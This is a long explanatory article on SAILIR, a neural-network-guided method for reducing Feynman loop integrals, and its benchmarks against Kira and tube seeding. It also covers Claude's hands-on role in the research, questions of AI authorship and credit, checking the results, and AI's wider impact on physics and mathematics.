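Suppose the generator starts with I(1) and adds the second identity to get I(1) + I(2) + 4 I(3), then adds the first to get 4 I(1) + 3 I(2) + 4 I(3). To simplify this sum, the program can use the second identity to replace I(3) with −¼ I(2), which leaves 4 I(1) + 2 I(2). It can then use the first identity to replace I(2) with −(3/2) I(1), which gives I(1) again. Exact reversal would instead start by subtracting the first identity, and I(3) would still be in the sum after that step.

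Shih proved that this works for any scramble. At each step, the program picks a recorded identity that contains the highest integral, solves it for that integral, and substitutes the solution into the expression and the other recorded identities. The identity it used drops out, and the remaining ones, with the same multipliers as before, still add up to the difference between the expression and the corner integral. So if the expression still contains an integral that needs removing, at least one of the unused identities must contain it too.

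Dilogarithm scrambles don't allow this rearrangement in general. A reflection may act on a term that exists only because of an earlier duplication, so the program has to undo the reflection first.

### Scoring a varying list of moves

A move in SAILIR pairs one of the nine identities with a seed. A move is legal only if its identity contains the integral the program is currently targeting for removal, either directly or after the program applies its earlier substitutions. There are endless possible seeds but typically only 10 to 100 legal moves, and the list changes with every expression.

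Shih borrowed the network's design from search engines, which have to rank a different set of documents for every query. The network turns each legal move into a list of numbers and uses attention to add information from the terms of the expression. A final layer then scores the move using this list and a summary of the expression, the earlier substitutions, the integral to be removed and the sector. Because each move gets its own score, the network can handle 10 moves or 100.

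This network has about 7.7 million weights, over 40 times as many as the dilogarithm network. Shih trained it on about a million steps from 80,000 scrambles. On scrambles not used in training, the network ranked the recorded move first 90.8% of the time and among the top five about 99% of the time.

### Workers that lower one integral by one level

The trained network could not reduce a complicated integral in a single run, even with a search. Shih attributed this to the difference between the training examples and the real task, and split the reduction into small jobs. Each job goes to a separate process, called a worker, which has to express one integral in terms of lower integrals from the same sector and any integrals from subsectors.

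The worker uses beam search, with 20 moves per expression and two beams instead of one, each holding 20 expressions. One beam keeps the expressions whose highest integral is lowest, and the other keeps those with the lowest total over all their integrals.

One of Shih's examples starts with I[1,2,1,1,1,1,−3] and takes three moves:

| Move | Integral replaced | Terms afterwards | Highest level left in the sector |
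|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I[1,2,1,1,1,1,−3] | 10 | (7,3) |
| 2 | I[1,1,1,1,1,2,−3] | 6 | (7,3) |
| 3 | I[1,1,1,1,2,1,−3] | 17 | (7,2) |

All the arithmetic is in the finite field with p = 1009, with fixed numbers for D and the masses. The first move gives

991 I[1,1,1,1,2,1,−3] + I[1,1,1,1,1,2,−3] + eight integrals from subsectors.

The squared factor is now the fifth or sixth instead of the second, so the level is still (7,3). The second move replaces the integral with the squared sixth factor by

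962 I[1,1,1,1,2,1,−3] + 973 I[1,1,1,1,1,1,−3] + four integrals from subsectors.

The coefficient of I[1,1,1,1,2,1,−3] becomes 991 + 962 = 1,953, which leaves a remainder of 944 after division by 1009. Several subsector integrals also cancel. The third move replaces this integral, the last at level (7,3), with two that have a numerator power of 2 and ten from subsectors. The highest level left in the sector is (7,2), so the worker has finished, although it has turned one integral into 17.

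A coordinating program stores the result and starts a new worker for each of the 17 integrals that no earlier worker has reduced. Stored results covered 60% to 75% of the integrals that came up in the tests. The levels can't go down forever, so if every worker succeeds, the process must end in master integrals.

Splitting the work this way also limits memory use. Each worker starts without any earlier substitutions and discards its own when it finishes, so it never has to store the whole problem.

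### The comparison with Kira

Shih compared SAILIR with Kira 3.1, a leading program based on Laporta's method, using Kira's default settings. The 16 test integrals all had six propagators and covered every combination of total denominator power from 10 to 13 and numerator power from 4 to 7. Shih distributed the denominator powers at random. Half of the results are below.

| Denominator power | Numerator power | Kira, seconds | SAILIR, seconds | Kira, memory | SAILIR, memory per worker |
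|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 8.4 | 601 | 0.16 GB | 2.8 GB |
| 13 | 4 | 36 | 1,508 | 0.64 GB | 2.7 GB |
| 10 | 5 | 26 | 1,318 | 0.35 GB | 3.2 GB |
| 13 | 5 | 105 | 1,719 | 0.92 GB | 3.3 GB |
| 10 | 6 | 103 | 1,232 | 1.1 GB | 2.8 GB |
| 13 | 6 | 371 | 1,947 | 2.7 GB | 3.3 GB |
| 10 | 7 | 1,040 | 4,852 | 4.6 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 | 7 | 3,087 | 3,240 | 8.7 GB | 3.4 GB |

Both programs reduced all 16 integrals to the 16 master integrals. Kira's memory use grew by a factor of 55, while a SAILIR worker always used between 2.7 and 3.6 GB. Kira needed less memory than a SAILIR worker for the 12 integrals with numerator powers of 4 to 6, but more for the four with a numerator power of 7.

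SAILIR took about 72 times as long as Kira on the simplest integral and about the same time on two of the most complicated ones. But it took 2.6 and 4.7 times as long as Kira on the other two integrals with a numerator power of 7. SAILIR's own time did not always rise with complexity, since it needed 4,223 seconds for an integral with powers 11 and 6 but only 1,496 for one with powers 11 and 7. With a single integral for each combination of powers, it is hard to tell how fast SAILIR's time grows with complexity.

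The network trained on scrambles of corner integrals, but it could reduce integrals to the 16 master integrals, three of which are not corner integrals. Shih considers this highly nontrivial, and it is good evidence that the network learned something general about the identities. But the search also contributes, because it determines where to stop and corrects the network's wrong first choices.

### Counting the memory and the time

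The 3 GB is for one worker, and many can run at once. Shih's computing cluster had about 330 processor slots available. The preprint describes each job as using a single processor, but also says that a worker spreads its algebra over 16 cores. These statements conflict if taken in their ordinary sense. With one core per worker, 330 workers could run at once, using about 1.1 terabytes. With 16 cores each, only about 20 could run, using about 70 GB, and each second of running time would use up to 16 times as much computing. In either case, a full cluster would use far more memory in total than Kira's 8.7 GB.

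The memory limit per worker is useful because memory spread over many machines is easier to provide than the same amount in one. A physicist with one small computer could also run the workers one after another. But the hardest integral took 26,553 jobs with a total of 138,247 search steps. To finish those within Kira's 51 minutes, a single worker would have to complete a step every 0.02 seconds, and each step involves scoring the legal moves for up to 40 expressions and trying up to 800 of those moves.

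SAILIR's times are also lower limits. They assume a processor is always free, so only jobs that must wait for each other's results add to the total. Shih says the real running time was typically 1.5 to 2 times as long, which would be 81 to 108 minutes for the hardest integral, compared with 51 for Kira. He blames the scheduling system for most of the delay and expects better software could remove it.

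Each run gives the coefficients for only one choice of D and the masses, as remainders after division by 1009. Physicists usually need formulas, which they can reconstruct from many such runs. The moves that work for one set of numbers almost always work for others, so SAILIR would not have to repeat its search every time. Kira can similarly record the order of elimination and reuse it, which Berman and colleagues describe as standard practice.

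The test integrals favour SAILIR. They have four to seven extra powers in the denominator, but Berman and colleagues point out that integrals in real calculations typically have few. High numerator powers are more common. At a numerator power of 7, Kira's memory use nearly doubled as the denominator power rose from 10 to 13. If that trend holds at lower denominator powers, Kira would need about 2.5 GB for an integral with only one extra power, which is less than a SAILIR worker uses.

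The triangle-box is also a small family. Shih calls it a "toy" setting in the abstract of a talk, *Learning to Unscramble with Agentic AI*. Families in current research can have hundreds of master integrals, and SAILIR needs a newly trained network for each family. Shih expects SAILIR's memory advantage to grow with more complicated integrals. This is plausible given how steeply Kira's memory use rises, but the tests stop soon after SAILIR starts to use less memory than Kira. He also suggests using Laporta's method for the simple sectors and SAILIR for those that need the most memory.

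### Does the reduction need a trained network?

Shih argues that no simple rule could replace the network, because most legal moves raise the level and a few of those are necessary. His example is I[1,0,−1,1,2,0,0], which has level (4,1). SAILIR's first move raises the highest level to (5,2). After eight moves, the highest integral in the sector has level (4,0), which completes the worker's task.

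Shih then tried two fixed rules on the same integral. The first always makes the move that keeps the highest level as low as possible. Its results got steadily worse, and after 50 steps the highest level was (4,5), with 21 integrals left to reduce in the sector. The second always makes the move that leaves the fewest unreduced integrals in the sector. It ended with one such integral at level (11,0), which he also counts as a failure.

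But the second rule had succeeded earlier. According to Shih's table, only one unreduced integral was left in any sector at step 11. Its level, (3,0), was lower than the starting level, so a SAILIR worker would have stopped there and reported success. That result is also tidier than SAILIR's, which left eight unreduced integrals. The rule went wrong only because it had to continue. One example is little evidence of how often such a rule would work, but this one doesn't support the claim that a simple rule can't work.

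Both rules also keep only one expression at a time and never return to an earlier one, while SAILIR keeps up to 40. For amplitudes, Fei and Liu got much better results from a fixed rule by keeping a list of expressions to try later. A fairer test of the network would give the fixed rules such a list, or let them keep up to 40 expressions as SAILIR does.

### Other ways to save memory

Most other AI work on this problem keeps Laporta's method and tries to choose the equations better. In *Reinforcement Learning and Metaheuristics for Feynman Integral Reduction* (2025), Mao Zeng had a network learn by trial and error the order in which to generate equations and eliminate integrals, but only for a one-loop family with two factors. In *Explainable AI-assisted optimization for Feynman integral reduction* (2026), Song, Yang and colleagues used a language model and an evolutionary algorithm to find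 a formula for ranking seeds, which greatly reduced the number of seeds for several families, including multi-loop ones. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), the two approaches have not yet been compared directly on multi-loop integrals.

Berman, Zeng and colleagues published tube seeding in June 2026. It uses only the seeds in a narrow strip connecting the integral being reduced to the master integrals, whereas conventional programs use all the seeds in a region around them. In the one-loop family with two factors, reducing the integral with powers a₁ and a₂ takes 2a₁ + 3a₂ − 5 seeds. That is 17 seeds for powers of 5 and 4, and 215 for powers of 50 and 40, compared with about 2,000 for a full rectangle.

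Several machine-learning methods found such strips independently. For a harder two-loop family, the double pentagon, an evolutionary algorithm narrowed 455 candidate seeds to 75 that formed a tube, five of which were unnecessary. The physicists turned this pattern into a general rule, so their program can reduce an integral without a neural network. The rule should also be easy to add to existing programs such as Kira.

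The double pentagon has 113 master integrals, about seven times as many as the triangle-box. Physicists can split its reduction into 11 smaller ones, called cuts, each of which leaves out all integrals that lack certain propagators. For an integral with a numerator power of 12 on one cut, tube seeding lowered the solving time from 46 minutes to 12 seconds and the memory from 78 to 2.8 GB. Real calculations usually need all the integrals up to a given numerator power, so Berman and colleagues also reduced the complete set of 66 with a numerator power of 10 and no extra powers in the denominator. This took 79 minutes and at most 21 GB of memory across all the cuts, compared with 7.4 hours and 220 GB for an efficient conventional choice of seeds.

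The program from Niu and colleagues also limits memory use, but without machine learning. It works through a family sector by sector and keeps only the useful equations from each. It starts new sectors only when enough memory is available within a limit the user sets. It completed a reduction in the four-loop family that involved 10 billion equations, too many to fit on one machine as a single system.

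These results weaken the case that physicists must abandon Laporta's method to overcome its memory limits. They do not show that SAILIR is worse, because the two programs have not been tested on the same integrals. Berman and colleagues mention SAILIR only once, as work on the same task "from a slightly different perspective". Tube seeding's memory use still grows with the numerator power, though only roughly in proportion, whereas a SAILIR worker's memory use stayed flat in Shih's tests. Tube seeding has also been tested on multi-loop integrals only with high numerator powers, not on integrals like Shih's, which have many extra powers in the denominator as well.

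## What Claude did and what the physicist did

Shih had no human co-author on either of his two preprints. He used Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, for the hands-on work. It gives a language model, Claude, a programmer's tools, such as a command line and a text editor, so the model can write a program, run it, read the output and decide what to try next. Shih used the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 versions of the model.

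Claude built and trained the small network that simplifies the equations, rather than simplifying them itself. A bad choice by the network can at worst leave an answer too long. But a mistake by Claude in the program that applies the identities, or in the one that counts successes, could make the published results wrong.

### The division of labour

In the acknowledgements, Shih writes that Claude "did all of the hands on work under my supervision". It wrote the code, trained, tested and tuned the networks, analysed the results, made the plots and tables, and contributed significantly to the text. He also says it contributed meaningfully to brainstorming and problem solving. Shih used almost the same words in the loop-integral preprint but left out the sentence about brainstorming.

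According to Rutgers, Shih came up with the Rubik's cube comparison. It is less clear who thought of the smaller ideas that the results depend on, such as giving equal credit to equivalent moves or rejecting any move that adds more than one term. All three public code repositories have names starting with "RL", the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, so the projects may have begun with an approach that Shih later dropped.

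Shih communicated with Claude entirely through text chat. In slides for a May 2026 talk, he said the work took about two months, compared with 6 to 12 months for a student. He did not specify whether each project took two months or both took two months together. The comparison is an estimate, since no student did the same work.

He found the projects both exhilarating and frustrating. Claude was "insanely fast but made tons of mistakes and kept forgetting things", and he told Rutgers that Claude sometimes repeated the same errors. He believes the projects would have failed without constant supervision, thorough validation and detailed cross-checking.

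Shih gives no examples of these mistakes, but other researchers who worked with Claude do. *spectroxide* (2026) describes a program that Claude wrote while physicists directed the physics. The program calculates distortions in the radiation left over from the early universe. Its code relied on dozens of interacting conventions, and Claude would return to wrong assumptions when a new session began. The physicists found it essential to keep a file of conventions, known bugs and earlier decisions. In *Using Large Language Models as a Co-Author in Undergraduate Quantum Group Research* (2026), Claude predicted that a computation would take "microseconds per entry", but it took minutes or hours. After that, the researcher asked Claude to time a small test first or admit that it did not know.

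Shih told Rutgers that Claude was working "like a graduate student would", because it did the work that a student normally does in his projects. The comparison fits Claude's tasks better than its faults, since a student usually remembers a correction at the next meeting and needs less supervision as the project goes on. In slides for an August talk, Shih replaced "graduate student" with "hands-on collaborator", without giving a reason.

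Shih describes these as risky projects that took him into new subfields, which makes it harder for a supervisor to notice when something looks wrong. Other physicists gave feedback on drafts of the preprints. Aurélien Dersy, who had worked on both earlier one-shot models, commented on the first, and Mao Zeng, a specialist in reducing loop integrals, commented on the second.

### Thanked, but not listed as an author

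Shih is listed as the sole author on both preprints and thanks Claude at the end, though a graduate student who did all the hands-on work on a paper would normally be listed as an author. The Rutgers physics department gave Claude more credit in a notice on its website, which describes the results as the work of "David (and Claude)".

The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) had raised the question of AI authorship in February, after GPT-5.2 Pro found short forms for a set of gluon amplitudes. Physicists have since disclosed their use of AI in different ways, but several have listed only humans as authors even when the model did much of the work. *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (2026), for example, lists only Parisi and Zamponi, although they write that Claude "essentially derived the proof by itself".

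In October 2026, *Simplified Parisi Ansatz III*, a paper on disordered magnets, thanked ChatGPT and three colleagues for discussions. It also declared that GPT-6 Astra had assisted with the research, writing and proofreading, and that the human authors had checked all the mathematical arguments and took full responsibility for the content. A month later, Fei and Liu acknowledged help from Claude and GPT models, mainly with programming and running the computations.

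The best argument for this convention is that authors are responsible for their work. They have to answer questions about it, correct it, and accept damage to their reputation if it is wrong. Claude can do only some of this. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), an account of one physicist supervising an AI agent that wrote cosmology software, concludes that the agent was a capable tool, "not a co-author and certainly not an independent researcher".

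The drawback is that an author list no longer shows who did the work. An acknowledgement makes up for this only if people read it, and Shih's abstracts do not mention Claude. Parisi and Zamponi went further by describing Claude's role in the abstract and depositing their full conversations with it in a public archive, where readers can look up the origin of an idea in their proof. Shih's preprints link to the code but not to the conversations.

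### How far to trust the results

A reader can check any single simplification by following its list of moves, whether a person or an AI system wrote the program.

The success rates are harder to verify because they also depend on the program that ran the tests. Fei and Liu re-ran Shih's released networks on the published amplitude test sets, which provided a check.

| Unsolved expressions | Four-point | Five-point | Six-point |
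|---|---|---|---|
| Shih | 11 of 9,869 | 36 of 10,256 | 63 of 9,934 |
| Fei and Liu | 10 of 10,020 | 38 of 10,270 | 61 of 9,934 |

Shih's run had 110 failures and Fei and Liu's had 109, each out of about 30,000 expressions. Exact agreement was unlikely, given the time limits and the small differences in test sets and scoring. They also used exact arithmetic to test whether the model's outputs equaled its inputs.

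The close match makes it very unlikely that Claude's evaluation code miscounted successes on a large scale. The match alone cannot rule out that test problems leaked into the training data, because a network that had memorised answers would do equally well in both runs. But the networks also solved over 99% of the 3,600 new problems that Fei and Liu generated with the lowest size limit, where memorised answers would not have helped.

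Other claims still rest on Shih's own tests. Fei and Liu ran the finished networks but did not train new ones, so they did not check the effects of training choices such as the multi-label loss. They also did not repeat the dilogarithm tests, the beam search on five-gluon expressions or the comparison between SAILIR and Kira. The code for all of these projects is public, so other physicists could run these checks.

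Some statements in the preprints contradict each other, such as the figures for backtracking and for the size of the five-point network. In the loop-integral preprint, the prime used for the arithmetic is 1009 in the main text and 2³¹ − 1 in an appendix. Anyone rebuilding the programs would have to check the code to see which figures are right.

Claude helped with the writing, but there is no evidence of whether it or Shih wrote the sentences containing these slips. People also make such mistakes when they change a program and forget to update part of a draft. As the sole author, Shih is responsible for them either way.

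Rerunning a program cannot show whether its authors drew the right conclusion or made the right comparison. It would not have exposed the flaw in Shih's test of simple rules for loop integrals, or revealed that his amplitude comparisons did not include an untrained search. He does not say whether he or Claude considered including one.

*Physics Is All You Need?* suggests that a supervisor cannot leave such questions to the AI system. The agent in that project could write, debug and validate software much faster than a physicist working alone, but it did not check on its own whether its whole approach was correct. The physicist had to raise that question, and relied on safeguards such as comparing the results with an established program and banning "fudge factors", arbitrary corrections that make results fit. The conclusion comes from a single project, but a flawed approach is the kind of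 error that a successful re-run would miss.

### Training physicists to supervise AI

Jack Hughes, the astrophysicist who chairs the Rutgers physics department, thinks working with AI agents could "massively accelerate our research" and sees an urgent need to train students and postdocs to do it. Shih already teaches his students and postdocs to guide systems like Claude and check what they produce. He expects universities may eventually need courses in "vibe coding" and "vibe research", in which a scientist explores ideas by directing an AI system instead of doing each step by hand.

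*Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) gives some idea of what work would be left for people. In eleven experiments, Claude Code did the implementation, which professors have traditionally given to research assistants. Claude Code could not reliably tell whether a technique already existed in the literature, and the paper describes formulating an important new problem as much harder than improving a published method. If implementation becomes easy with AI, research assistants may instead need to be good at recognizing whether a technique is new and formulating problems.

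Many students learn to recognise a suspicious result by writing programs that go wrong and finding out why. Shih had worked on machine learning in particle physics for years before he supervised Claude, so he knew what to cross-check. A student who starts by supervising would have to learn this in some other way, and neither Hughes nor Shih explains how. In his May slides, Shih asked how to protect the future of graduate students and postdocs. He dropped that question from the August version but still called for urgent training in what he described as an "amazing but flawed tool". In both versions, he also asked how physics will maintain quality and cope with a flood of papers.

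Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, does not share Hughes's enthusiasm. She sees potential for both help and harm, and is helping to write a policy statement on AI in physics. Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) reported that she had never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy selected 278 projects for funding under a programme to bring AI into scientific research.

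### "10,000 Einsteins"

In the Rutgers feature, Shih said that whether AI systems will become fully autonomous or remain tools is "the trillion-dollar question." He said some people expect "10,000 Einsteins" that will make human scientists obsolete and leave them watching AI do research. He did not know whether that would happen, but he thought AI was much more likely to let scientists do more than they can today.

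ColliderBench, a test that Shih developed with colleagues, supported his caution. An AI agent receives a paper on a search for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider, along with public simulation tools, and has to reproduce one of the paper's histograms. This takes some physical intuition and guesswork, because the papers often leave out crucial details and the public tools differ from the ones the experimenters used. The first version had ten tasks. Stronger models did better, but in Shih's August slides no agent working alone had beaten one working with a human. Those results included GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

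Parisi and Zamponi's proof concerns jamming, the point at which a disordered collection of grains or spheres becomes so dense that it turns rigid. In 2014, they and three colleagues described the transition using three numbers, a, b and c. Calculations gave a = 0.29213… and b = 0.70787…, which add up to 1. More precise calculations kept giving the same sum, but nobody could prove that a + b = 1. The equation matters because it connects two kinds of stability that physicists had studied separately, one in the theory's equations and one in the network of forces between the spheres.

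The proof uses two functions from the theory. The function p₁(t) is always positive because it comes from a probability, and f(t) falls from 1 to 0 without leaving that range. The key step is to multiply the equation for p₁ by f(1−f) and integrate. After integration by parts and some cancellations, this gives

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K,

where K = ∫ p₁ f(1−f) dt, N = ∫ p₁ f²(1−f) dt and D = ∫ p₁ (f′)² dt. The 2014 work had already shown that D = 2N, so the left side is zero. K is positive, because p₁ is positive and f(1−f) is never negative and not always zero. So 1 − a − b must be zero.

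Parisi and Zamponi used 40 prompts in their main conversation with Opus 4.7, a later version than Shih used. They first had it solve the equations numerically and asked for a proof only at the end. They pointed out inconsistencies in an early version, which Claude corrected, and cut some passages they found obscure and unnecessary. In *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*, Lee (2026) gives a less flattering account, reporting that the first proof had many errors and needed several rounds of revision. But the approach was right, and the two physicists had missed it for years. They wrote in their paper that they had been "looking for something deeper".

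Claude's contribution here was larger than the one Shih describes, because it included the main idea. The problem also suited Claude unusually well, because the statement to prove was precise, the numbers left little doubt that it was true, and the proof was short enough for two experts to check by hand.

In mathematics, where many problems are like this, AI has gone much further. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) reports on a panel discussion at MIT in November. By then, companies were running thousands of agents on a single problem and solving some decades-old open questions in hours. Bryna Kra, a mathematician at Northwestern University, said that the previous two months had changed mathematics more than the previous hundred years. For well-defined problems, AI systems are already more than the research assistants that Shih described in April.

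It is less clear how much of this carries over to physics. *Vibe physics*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that problems in theoretical physics are often vaguer than those in mathematics and depend more on physical intuition than on searching for a formal proof. In Shih's project, shortening a given amplitude was a well-defined problem that a program can now solve without help, but deciding that the problem was worth solving, and what to compare the solution with, took more judgement.

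Some mathematicians also doubt that solving problems is enough. "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding," Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said at the MIT discussion. With the amplitude programs, for example, a physicist would learn little from reading the 108 correct moves in one of Fei and Liu's derivations of the Parke–Taylor formula, but studying the formula itself has led to several discoveries.
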